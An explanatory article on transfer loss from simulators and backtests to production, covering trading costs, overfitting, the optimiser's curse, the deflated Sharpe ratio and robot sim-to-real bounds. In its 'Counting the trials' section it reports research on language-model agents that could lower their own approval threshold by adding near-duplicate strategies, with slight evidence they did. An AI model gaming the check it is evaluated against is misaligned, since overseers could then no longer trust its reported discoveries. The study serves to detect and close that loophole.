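# Why policies optimised in a simulator or backtest fail in production

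## What a simulator leaves out, and three ways performance is lost

People who build trading systems, robots and online services usually test many versions of a decision rule in simulation and deploy the one that scores best. That version often does worse in use than it did in the simulation. For example, a trading strategy with excellent simulated profits may lose money in the market, or a robot that could do a backflip in simulation may fall when it tries one in the real world.

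A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a trading strategy turns prices into orders, and a robot's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands. A *simulator* is any model that scores a policy without running it in the real setting. An *optimiser* searches among policies for one with a high score, and can be a learning algorithm running millions of trials or an analyst changing settings by hand. *Production* is the real setting where the policy is used, and *transfer loss* is the policy's performance in the simulator minus its performance in production.

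The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in one policy's results between the two. Transfer loss is the performance gap with its sign kept, so it is negative when a policy does better in reality. A simulator may be wrong in many respects that never affect a given policy, so the policy can transfer successfully, with a small performance gap, even when the reality gap is large.

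In finance the usual simulator is a *backtest*, which *Portfolio Backtesting* (Palomar, 2025) defines as a historical simulation of how a strategy would have performed over a past period. A typical backtest replays recorded prices, which stay the same no matter how many shares the strategy buys.

### One backtest, step by step

Suppose an analyst tests a trading strategy on five years of daily prices for the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The strategy buys a share when its closing price is above the average of its last ten closes, and sells it short when the price is below. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.) If the analyst uses today's list of members, the test leaves out firms that went bankrupt or dropped out of the index during those five years, even though nobody trading at the time could have known which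 firms those would be. Practitioners call this survivorship bias.

At the end of each day, the program compares the closing price with the ten-day average and produces a *signal* to buy or sell. The backtest assumes that every number in the calculation was available at that moment. Prices usually were, but company accounts may not have been, since firms publish them well after the quarter ends and sometimes revise them. A misaligned date in the code causes a similar error by crediting the strategy with the price rise that triggered the signal. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, a section of Palomar's book, cites a moving-average strategy from 2015 whose seemingly amazing performance vanished under a proper backtest.

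The signal becomes an *order* for a certain number of shares, and the analyst assumes that it will be filled. A short seller must first borrow the shares, and typical backtests set the borrowing fee to zero or to the same level for every share. During the 2008 financial crisis, borrowing fees rose sharply and regulators banned short sales of some financial shares.

The next step is the *fill*, the trade that results from the order. A simple backtest fills the whole order at once, at the closing price. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies of trading systems built on large language models (LLMs), points out that a signal calculated from the closing price normally cannot be traded at that same close, so the real order gets a later price.

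The program calculates profit by multiplying each position by the next price change and adding up the results. This assumes that trading is free and that orders do not move the price.

Finally, the program reduces five years of profits to one *score*, most often the Sharpe ratio, which the economist William Sharpe introduced in 1966. Kidd (2011), in *The Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio*, defines it as the average return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that returns 12% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 if safe government bills pay 4%. Analysts with daily data compute the ratio per day and multiply it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, because the average return grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows with the square root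 of time if daily returns are independent. Kidd warns that the ratio penalises large gains as heavily as large losses and does not suit strategies with lopsided returns. Anyone who uses it to choose a strategy also assumes that one five-year history is a fair sample of the future.

### How a missing cost reverses a ranking

*Friction* is anything that makes acting costly or imperfect. Brokers charge commission. The price for buying a share is slightly higher than the price for selling it, and a trader who buys and later sells pays this difference, the *spread*. Orders arrive late, and some fill only in part or not at all. A large order uses up the best offers and moves the price against the trader, which is *market impact*. *Slippage* is the difference between the price in the backtest and the price the trader got. Traders measure these costs in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage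 point. The more a strategy trades relative to its capital (its *turnover*), the more these costs reduce its returns.

Hypothetical strategy A makes 250 round trips a year (a round trip is a purchase and the later sale) and gains 8 basis points on each before costs. Strategy B makes only 10 round trips a year but gains 60 basis points on each before costs. Both use their whole capital on every trip, and we ignore compounding.

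| Cost per round trip | Strategy A, return per year | Strategy B, return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 basis points | 20% | 6% |
| 5 basis points | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 basis points | −5% | 5% |

If the true cost is 10 basis points per trip, an optimiser that ignores costs picks the worse strategy. Omitting that cost inflates A's annual return by 25 percentage points and B's by only 1, because A pays it 250 times a year. The two strategies earn the same return at a cost of about 5.8 basis points, so the frictionless backtest always overstates A's return but picks the wrong strategy only when the cost is above that figure. A longer search makes the problem worse, because any extra trade with a gross gain above zero, even one basis point, improves a frictionless score. The optimiser therefore drifts towards strategies that trade more and earn less on each trade.

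Real strategies show the same pattern. In *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks* (2019), machine-learned strategies traded about ten times as much as a benchmark that held its assets, and most stayed profitable only up to a cost of 4 basis points. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) makes almost the same comparison as A and B, keeping the past decisions of three portfolios of 82 stocks fixed and changing only the cost. An equally weighted portfolio traded most and fell behind a less active one when the cost reached about 31 basis points per unit of turnover. The third portfolio also traded less than the equally weighted one but did worst at every cost up to 100 basis points, so low turnover does not make up for a poor strategy.

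Trading costs are only one of the frictions that can change how policies rank. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ran twelve trading policies on identical artificial price paths under six sets of execution rules. On volatile paths with two assets, replacing near-ideal fills with delay, market impact and incomplete fills moved the top policy to sixth and the ninth to second. Agreement between the two rankings (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation) was 0.21, compared with 0.82 on calm paths. The uncertainty ranges for those figures overlap, and each Sharpe ratio rests on only twelve returns. When Xue ranked the same policies by total return, agreement on the volatile paths was 0.70. Much of the change in ranking therefore came from estimating risk from so few returns.

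Ledoit and Wolf (2025) write in *Markowitz portfolios under transaction costs* that most academic studies of portfolio selection either ignore trading costs or treat them unrealistically. Xu and colleagues could assess cost reporting in 14 of their 18 studies. Seven of those 14 disclosed nothing relevant about costs, and none met the full standard, which requires a stated commission and at least one other friction.

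### A backflip with massless legs

Robots fail in the same way. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining*, trained a four-legged robot to backflip in a simulator that treats its legs as massless, which speeds up training. The policy completed the flip in that simulator. The real robot, a Unitree Go1, has legs with mass, and extending them makes its body harder to turn, so it rotated too little and landed on its back. The team then continued training while raising the simulated leg mass in small steps from 1% of its true value to 100%, and the new policy succeeded in nine of ten consecutive flips. Leg mass may not explain the whole improvement, because the fuller simulator also included motor behaviour and delays, and randomly varied friction and other conditions.

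The massless-leg simulator also produced a trot, which partly worked on the real Go1. The robot stayed upright, but its speed was typically off by 0.53 metres per second from a target of 1, compared with 0.28 after training with leg mass. A trot depends much less on leg inertia than a backflip does, just as strategy B depends less on free trading than strategy A does. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well purely because of a simulator's inaccuracies, for instance by sliding along simulated walls that would stop a real robot. This is called *simulator exploitation*, and it can happen without anyone intending it, because the optimiser keeps whatever raises the score.

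A large transfer loss doesn't always change how policies rank. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies for a low-cost robot arm in a simulator and on the physical arm, using the same 45 arrangements of objects. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points, but the ranking was the same. Hickok attributes much of the failure on one task to a plastic bin that was far lighter in reality than in the simulator, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. Transfer loss can even be slightly negative. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) reports that policies for a flexible robot succeeded 73% of the time on each of two tasks in simulation, and 76% and 78% on the real machine. There were only 21 and 23 real trials, so one or two different outcomes would have reversed the difference.

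### Chance, simulator error and change

Missing costs and massless legs are both cases of *simulator error*, in which the winning policy relies on something false. Simulator error includes errors in the data, such as survivorship bias and misdated accounts, as well as wrong physics or prices.

Performance can also disappear because of *chance*. When an analyst tests many strategies on the same stretch of history, the highest score is usually partly due to luck, which does not carry over. *The Dangers of Backtesting*, another section of Palomar's book, notes that it takes relatively few trials to find a strategy with a spuriously high score. This problem, called *overfitting*, would occur even in a simulator that modelled every cost and physical law correctly.

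The last source of loss is *change* in the world after the test, whether independent of the policy or in reaction to it. Robot joints wear, customers alter their habits, and rival traders copy a profitable strategy until the profit is gone. Market impact can involve both simulator error and change. A backtest could have included the price movement that an order causes as it fills, so leaving it out is simulator error. It counts as change when other traders alter their behaviour in response over the following months.

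The three sources add up. Let S be the policy's score in the backtest, M its average score if the same simulator could run on unlimited history of the same kind, P₀ its average in production under the conditions of the recorded period, and P₁ its average in production now. Then

S − P₁ = (S − M) + (M − P₀) + (P₀ − P₁)

where the brackets hold chance, simulator error and change, in that order. Suppose strategy A's 8 basis points per trip were partly luck and its lasting gain was 6. Its frictionless return falls from 20% to 15%. Costs of 10 basis points take it to −10%. If competitors then reduce the gain to 5 basis points, it ends at −12.5%. Of the total loss of 32.5 percentage points, chance accounts for 5, simulator error for 25 and change for 2.5. These proportions are invented, and in another strategy chance or change could dominate.

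US law requires a warning about two of the three. Regulation 4.41 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, requires a printed statement beside simulated trading results. The statement mentions lack of liquidity, meaning too few willing buyers or sellers, which is a source of simulator error. It also mentions "the benefit of hindsight", which allows chance to inflate the results. The CFTC (2007) said the statement was meant to alert prospective customers to the limitations of such results.

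### Which evidence detects which source

| Evidence | Chance | Simulator error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical argument | Predicts its size from the number of trials | Shows when optimisation makes it worse | Only under assumptions about the change |
| New data in the same simulator | Yes | No | Yes, if conditions differ |
| Same data, different simulator settings | No | Yes, for the settings varied | No |
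| Paper trading (simulated orders on live prices) | Yes | Hindsight errors, but not false fills | Yes |
| Simulator and reality over the same period | Little | Yes | Only reactions to the policy |
| Results before and after launch | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest | Mixed with the rest |

Testing on new data is the standard defence against overfitting, but it would not expose the problem with strategy A. Another ten years of prices, again without costs, would show A earning about 20% a year and seem to confirm that it works. Agreement between simulators can also mislead, because they may all leave out the same thing. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) describes 15 strategies run through five independent backtesting programs. The five programs agreed exactly at zero cost but diverged once the researchers included costs.

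Repeating a test is another check that people often use against the wrong source of error. Xu and colleagues describe FinMem, an LLM trading agent. Its developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period and also reported five repeated trials. Repeated trials measure how much the result varies with the model's randomness, but they don't correct for the luck involved in choosing the setting by its test-period return.

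Live trading exposes a policy to all three sources at once, so the cause of a loss cannot be identified from the loss alone. Live trading is also a slow test. If strategy A's returns have a standard deviation of 10% a year, one month's return varies by about 2.9 percentage points through luck alone, while the gap between its predicted and true monthly returns is only 2.1 points. A month of live trading could therefore easily fail to reveal the gap.

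Running a simulator alongside live trading is more informative, because both run in the same market. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compares backtests, paper trading and live trading of four methods from 24 August to 21 September 2026. Three of the four earned less live than on paper, by up to 6.38 percentage points. Averaged across the methods, paper results were still closer to live results than backtests were on all five performance measures. A general market shift cannot explain differences within the same four weeks, so the likely causes are execution and any randomness in the methods' decisions.

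## Theory of chance: why the best of many backtests is overrated

An analyst who backtests many strategies and picks the one with the highest score should expect to earn less than that score, because lucky strategies are more likely to score highest. This holds even if the backtest has no simulator error and the future resembles the past.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It affects any choice among options with estimated values, such as oil fields, research projects or trading strategies. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average.

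### Why the winning estimate is too high

The proof takes three lines in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Write v for an option's true value and e for its estimate. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(c) − v(b) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no estimate is higher than c's. The last expression averages zero because b's estimate is unbiased. The first expression is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate. It is never less than the last expression, so its average is at least zero. The average is above zero if luck sometimes makes the analyst choose an option other than b.

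The size of the disappointment depends on the number of options. If two options are equally good, and each estimate is independently one unit too high or too low with equal probability, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time. The winning estimate is therefore too high by half a unit on average (0.75 − 0.25). More generally, if each of N independent estimates is below x with probability F(x), the highest is below x with probability F(x)ᴺ, because all N must be. This probability shrinks as N grows. For equally good options with normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculated an average disappointment of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

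Two things reduce the disappointment. If the errors are positively correlated, the estimates tend to be too high or too low together, so luck has less effect on which one is chosen. Real differences between the options also help, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their correction (2007) fixed a simulation error that had understated the disappointment. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, but the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported.

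If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best pick, but its expected performance should be lowered. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. Suppose true Sharpe ratios among candidate strategies average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the backtest adds luck with a standard deviation of 0.45. The best guess of a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is then its backtested ratio multiplied by 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.45²), or about 55%, so a score of 1.5 becomes 0.8. If true Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same score becomes about 0.25.

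The Bayesian correction removes the curse entirely if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim asks where the analyst should get the prior. One answer is to estimate it from the whole set of options, which is called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method and that the blogger's own paper used it a year later.

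### The best of N strategies with no skill

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) used the theory of maxima to ask how high the best backtested Sharpe ratio would be if no strategy had any skill, meaning that every true Sharpe ratio was zero.

The luck in the Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill depends on the length of the backtest. Suppose the strategy's returns have standard deviation σ and the backtest records q of them a year for y years. The average of those yq returns typically misses its true value of zero by σ/√(yq). Dividing by σ to get a Sharpe ratio, and multiplying by √q to annualise it, gives a standard error of 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years of data. The number of returns per year cancels out, so recording them hourly instead of daily does not make the estimate of the strategy's Sharpe ratio more precise.

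The best of N independent strategies therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of E[max]/√y, where E[max] is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). For large N,

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))

Here Z⁻¹(p) is the level that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. γ appears because the distribution of the maximum of many normal draws, suitably rescaled, approaches the standard Gumbel distribution, whose mean is γ.

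For 45 trials, the two Z⁻¹ terms are 2.01 and 2.40, so E[max] is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or 2.24. With five years of data, we divide this by √5, which is also 2.24, so the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.0. For 1,000 trials, E[max] is about 3.25 and the expected best Sharpe ratio is about 1.45.

| Independent trials | E[max] | Expected best Sharpe ratio on five years of data | Years of data at which the expected best is 1.0 |
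|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 14.9 |

The last column is what Bailey and colleagues call the *minimum backtest length*. To derive it, set E[max]/√y equal to a chosen Sharpe ratio S and solve for y:

y = (E[max] / S)² < 2 ln(N) / S²

The expression on the right is an upper bound because E[max] is always below √(2 ln N). With two years of data, the best of seven trials has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1. A strategy with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, and on one year of data the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6.

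When 45 worthless configurations are tested on five years of data, the best Sharpe ratio is 1.0 on average, and the chance that at least one configuration reaches 1.0 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. They acknowledge that a backtest can meet the minimum length and still be badly overfit.

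The table also shows that the expected best Sharpe ratio rises slowly with the number of trials. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 trials raises it by less than 0.3. If returns are roughly normal, it would take billions of independent trials for luck alone to produce an expected best of 3 on five years of data. A ratio that high needs another explanation, which could be real skill or an error in the simulator.

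### Tuning a rule on a random walk

In a random walk, each price change is drawn at random, independently of earlier ones, so no trading rule can predict it. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices this way, about four years' worth, and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the month to enter, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to buy or sell short. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A statistical test that treated this rule as the only one tried gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

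For 8,800 independent trials, the formula gives an expected best score of about 1.9. The actual best score, 1.27, is what roughly 100 independent trials would produce on average. One random walk is weak evidence for any exact number, but a large gap is expected. A rule that enters on the eleventh day and holds for four days makes almost the same trades as one that holds for five, so the 8,800 combinations amount to far fewer independent trials.

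*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) presents an online version of the demonstration, which tunes the rule on one random walk and tests it on another. Over 400 runs, the tuned rules' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 on the first walk and zero on the second. In half of those runs, the program tried 55,000 combinations on ten years of simulated data. In one example, the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.59 on the first walk to −0.18 on the second.

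A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of zero before costs loses money after trading costs. Bailey, Borwein and their co-authors argue that overfitting can push the ratio below zero even before costs. They simulated strategies whose cumulative profit tends to drift back to a long-run level, closing half the gap every 138 observations. Strategies that did best in the first half of the data tended to do worst in the second, because an unusually good run left their profit further above that level. They consider this relevant to real funds because most hedge funds' returns are correlated over time. However, they built the reversal into the simulation, so it cannot show how often real strategies behave this way.

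### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, converted the theory into a test of the winning strategy. It has two steps. The analyst first calculates the best Sharpe ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

threshold = √V × E[max]

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. This replaces the 1/y of the zero-skill formula with the spread that the search actually produced. The analyst then calculates how confidently the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, exceeds the threshold:

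DSR = Φ( (SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + (g₄ − 1) SR² / 4) )

T is the number of returns, and both SR and the threshold are per period, not annualised. Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis g₄ rises with the frequency of extreme returns and is 3 for a normal distribution. For a strategy that beats the threshold, negative skewness and high kurtosis both lower the result. The test needs SR, T, g₃ and g₄ from the winner's returns, and N and V from the record of the search. Analysts commonly require a result of at least 0.95.

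In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied the test to an AI agent built on the language model GPT-4.1. The agent composed 100 strategies for large US stocks and tested them on data from 2017 to 2021, with trading costs included. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. The threshold for the 102 trials the system recorded was 1.21. The strategy exceeded it by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors on five years of data, so its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86 and it failed the test. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had never seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding the stocks.

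The test can also reject strategies that go on to make money. Gencay repeated a shorter search five times, with 18 trials each, and every run selected the same type of strategy. The winners were all profitable on the unseen data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, yet their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Holding the market did about as well over the same years, so this does not prove that the test rejected real skill, but it shows how little a few years of data can establish. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero, even if it was not picked from many trials.

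### Counting the trials

The number of backtests tried, N, is the hardest input to get right, because analysts rarely record their failed attempts. Suppose an adviser sends stock forecasts to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share will rise and half that it will fall. The adviser writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, and continues this way for ten rounds in total. Ten people have then seen ten correct forecasts in a row. They cannot know about the other 10,230, just as an investor who sees one good backtest does not know how many the analyst discarded.

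Even honest analysts undercount the backtests that shaped their strategy. *The Dangers of Backtesting* recommends logging every backtest run on a dataset, but also points out that anyone expert enough to produce a flawless backtest has already run a great many over the years. Many of those used the same market history, and a log of the current project won't include them.

Software that generates strategies can log every attempt automatically. But the attempts are often near-copies, which can push the threshold in either direction. Near-copies provide fewer independent chances to be lucky, so using the full count for N makes the threshold too high. They also have similar Sharpe ratios, which lowers V and makes the threshold too low.

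*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up to the AI agent study, measured both effects in 53 searches by two language models. About 100 strategies amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Using the full count of strategies raised the annual Sharpe ratio threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

The effect on V creates a loophole if the search program can influence the threshold it has to beat. After 100 trials, one more strategy with an exactly average score raises E[max] by about 0.1% but lowers √V by 0.5%, so the threshold falls. A program could therefore get a strategy approved by also testing mediocre near-copies. When Gençay inserted 30 such near-copies into recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum value for V in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and never allowing the threshold to go down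 eliminated it. There was only slight evidence that the language models exploited the loophole. Near-copies made up 69% of strategies when the model could see a threshold that could fall and 65% when it could not see a threshold, with three runs of each.

Of the 37 searches that had to beat the threshold, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without a threshold reported a strategy. On unseen data, no chosen strategy in either group had a Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero, which supports the reports of no discovery. But the Sharpe ratio estimates were typically uncertain by about 0.9 in either direction, so the test could have missed modest skill. Gençay did not plant any strategy known to be profitable, so the experiment does not measure how often the threshold would reject a good one.

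Another approach is to keep near-copies out of the count. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program in which a language model proposes trading rules and fixed code tests them. The code rejects near-duplicates before testing and keeps a log in which any edit leaves a trace. In one project, the model's thirteenth run produced a rule for selling options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The rule's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the data used to find it, 3.34 on a further six months used to confirm it, and 0.26 on a last six months that the program allows each project to use only once.

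An annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, so luck could account for much of that fall, although the options market may also have changed. The rule came from the thirteenth run, so a fair trial count would include the twelve before it.

### What the theory omits

Everything above assumes that a backtest score is an unbiased estimate of what the strategy would earn, so correcting for the optimiser's curse does not correct a simulator's systematic errors. For example, Strategy A earned 20% a year when trading was free. If its returns have a standard deviation of 10% and we ignore the risk-free rate, its Sharpe ratio is 2. Suppose it was the best of 100 independent trials on five years of data, and the trials' Sharpe ratios varied only as much as luck alone would produce. The threshold is then 1.13 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is about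 0.97, so the strategy passes. It still loses 5% a year once trading costs 10 basis points per trip.

Gencay tested an extreme case by planting a strategy that used the next day's return. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on the original data and 51.5 on the unseen data, where it still used the next day's return. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum.

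## Theory of simulator error: how optimisation finds the mistakes

Suppose a simulator scores 100 possible actions. Ninety-nine have a true reward of 0.5, which the simulator scores correctly. The last has a true reward of 0, but the simulator scores it 0.6. The simulator's mean absolute error is 0.6/100, or 0.006, which makes it look very accurate. But an optimiser picks the one bad action because it has the highest score, and gets a reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

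An action picked at random would earn 0.495 on average, and the simulator would predict 0.501. The prediction is wrong by 0.006 for a random choice and by 0.6 for the optimised choice, a hundred times as much. More testing in the same simulator won't reveal the error, because the bad action scores 0.6 every time.

The direction of the error matters. If the simulator scored one of the good actions at 0 instead, the optimiser would lose nothing, because many other actions also yield 0.5. Underestimating an action does harm only if that action is better than the alternatives.

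*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same point about learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. Such a network can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial prediction wrong, and a policy can learn to return repeatedly to the situation where that error occurs.

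### The loss is at most twice the largest error

Write J(π) for the true value of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its simulated value. Let D be the largest gap between the two among all the policies that the optimiser could choose. Let π* be the truly best policy and π̂ the one that scores best in the simulator. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most D. The middle one is at most zero, because no policy scores higher in the simulator than π̂. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2D. Lobel and Parr (2024) derive the bound this way in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The transfer loss is the last bracket alone, so it is at most D.

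In the 100-action example, D is 0.6, so the bound is 1.2, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. The shortfall reaches 2D only if the simulator understates the best policy by D and overstates the chosen one by D. For example, suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and the simulator scores both at 0.5. D is then 0.5, and an optimiser that chooses the second action falls short by 1, which is 2D.

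An error that affects every policy's score equally does not change their ranking, but an unequal error can. Ignoring a trading cost of 10 basis points per round trip inflates strategy A's annual return by 24 percentage points more than strategy B's. A leads by only 14 points in the backtest, so an analyst who picks A ends up 10 points worse off than with B. If the backtest had instead left out only a data fee that cost each strategy 2 points, B would have come first in both the backtest and the market.

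An inaccurate simulator can still lead to the best policy. *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) states that, for this to happen, the action that looks best in the simulator must also be the best one in reality in every situation. The rest of the simulator's predictions can be wrong.

The 2D bound is hard to apply because D is hard to measure. It is a maximum over every policy the optimiser might choose, and a developer can usually try only a few of them in reality. Someone who checked ten of the 100 actions at random would miss the bad one 90% of the time.

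### How errors grow with the horizon

Most policies act many times, and an early mistake in the simulation can affect everything after it. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) introduced the *simulation lemma*, which puts an upper limit on the total effect. The lemma comes from reinforcement learning, the study of algorithms that learn a policy by trial and error.

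The lemma applies to a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state, the policy picks an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the system moves to a new state. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. (This γ is not the constant in the formula for the best of N backtests.) The weights add up to h = 1/(1 − γ), the *effective horizon*. Since each reward is at most 1, h is also the highest discounted total any policy can earn. With γ at 0.99, h is 100.

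Let ρ be the simulator's largest error in the expected reward for one step. Let δ be the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. For example, if a robot falls on 3% of steps in reality and 2% in the simulator, δ is 0.01. If V is a policy's true value from some starting state and V̂ its simulated value, then

|V̂ − V| ≤ hρ + h(h − 1)δ

Each step adds one reward error, so the total effect grows in proportion to the horizon h. A wrong next state can distort all the rewards that follow, which can total up to h, and this can happen at every step, so the second term grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

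Lobel and Parr showed that the lemma is far too pessimistic over long horizons. It adds a fresh error of δ at every step, even after the errors add up to more than 100% of the probability. They tracked how much the true and simulated probabilities still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. If the simulated rewards are correct, the bound becomes

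|V̂ − V| ≤ h × (h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The table gives the largest possible error as a percentage of the highest total that a policy can earn.

| Probability on wrong next states (δ) | Horizon 10, original lemma | Horizon 10, Lobel and Parr | Horizon 100, original lemma | Horizon 100, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 9% | 8.3% | 99% | 49.7% |
| 5% | 45% | 31% | 495% | 83.2% |

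Lobel and Parr's bound is the lowest possible in general, because some systems reach it. For example, a simulated robot might get a reward of 1 per step and never fall, while the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step and gets nothing after a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, the policy's simulated value is 100 and its true value is about 50.

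### Errors count only where the policy goes

The bounds above use the worst error anywhere in the simulator. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, a University of Washington lecture, gives an exact version for a simulator with correct rewards. In words, it is

simulated value − true value = γ × the sum, over all states and actions, of (discounted number of simulated visits) × (error in the expected value of the next state)

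An error in the simulator has no effect if the policy never reaches it there, or if the states the simulator fails to distinguish have the same value. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that omits the static predicts the picture badly but still gives the correct value for every policy.

Optimisation changes which states the policy visits. Suppose the simulator is wrong about one state, which made up 1% of visits under the policy that collected the data. If the optimised policy visits that state at every step, it will encounter the error a hundred times as often, but an accuracy score computed on the original data would not change. Dann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring accuracy in the states that the policies of interest reach. They also train the simulator against a policy that searches for its errors.

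### Simulation optimisation bias

Engineers rarely know a robot's exact mass or friction, so many of them train a policy on a set of simulators with different values. The policy can still fit that particular set too closely. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, defined a measure of this effect. Let J(π, ξ) be the value of policy π in a simulator with physical parameters ξ, and suppose the engineer draws n sets of parameters at random. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

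E[ max over π of the average of J(π, ξ₁), …, J(π, ξₙ) ] − max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

where E means the average over random draws. The first term is the score that the optimiser can expect to reach on its n simulators. The second is the best average that any policy achieves over all possible simulators.

The bias is never negative, because this is another case of the optimiser's curse. Here the luck comes from the choice of simulators rather than the stretch of market history. The bias tends to shrink as n grows.

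To illustrate how optimisation finds simulation errors, Muratore and colleagues imagine a person in a catapult on either Mars or Venus, who must set the spring to fly as low as possible without knowing which planet it is. Even with 30 random draws of the planet, the lowest average height in simulation was about 0.9 metres below the lowest true average that any setting could achieve.

The definition assumes that the real robot comes from the same distribution as the simulators. Drawing more simulators removes the error that comes from which ones happened to be drawn, but not an error that they all share. If every simulator treats the robot's legs as massless, the bias can fall to zero and the real robot will still land on its back. This bias therefore counts as chance in the breakdown of transfer loss into chance, simulator error and change.

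### Reversed preferences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) looks at how a simulator ranks policies, not at how large its errors are. It calls a simulator exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

In other words, π earns more in reality but π′ scores higher in the simulator.

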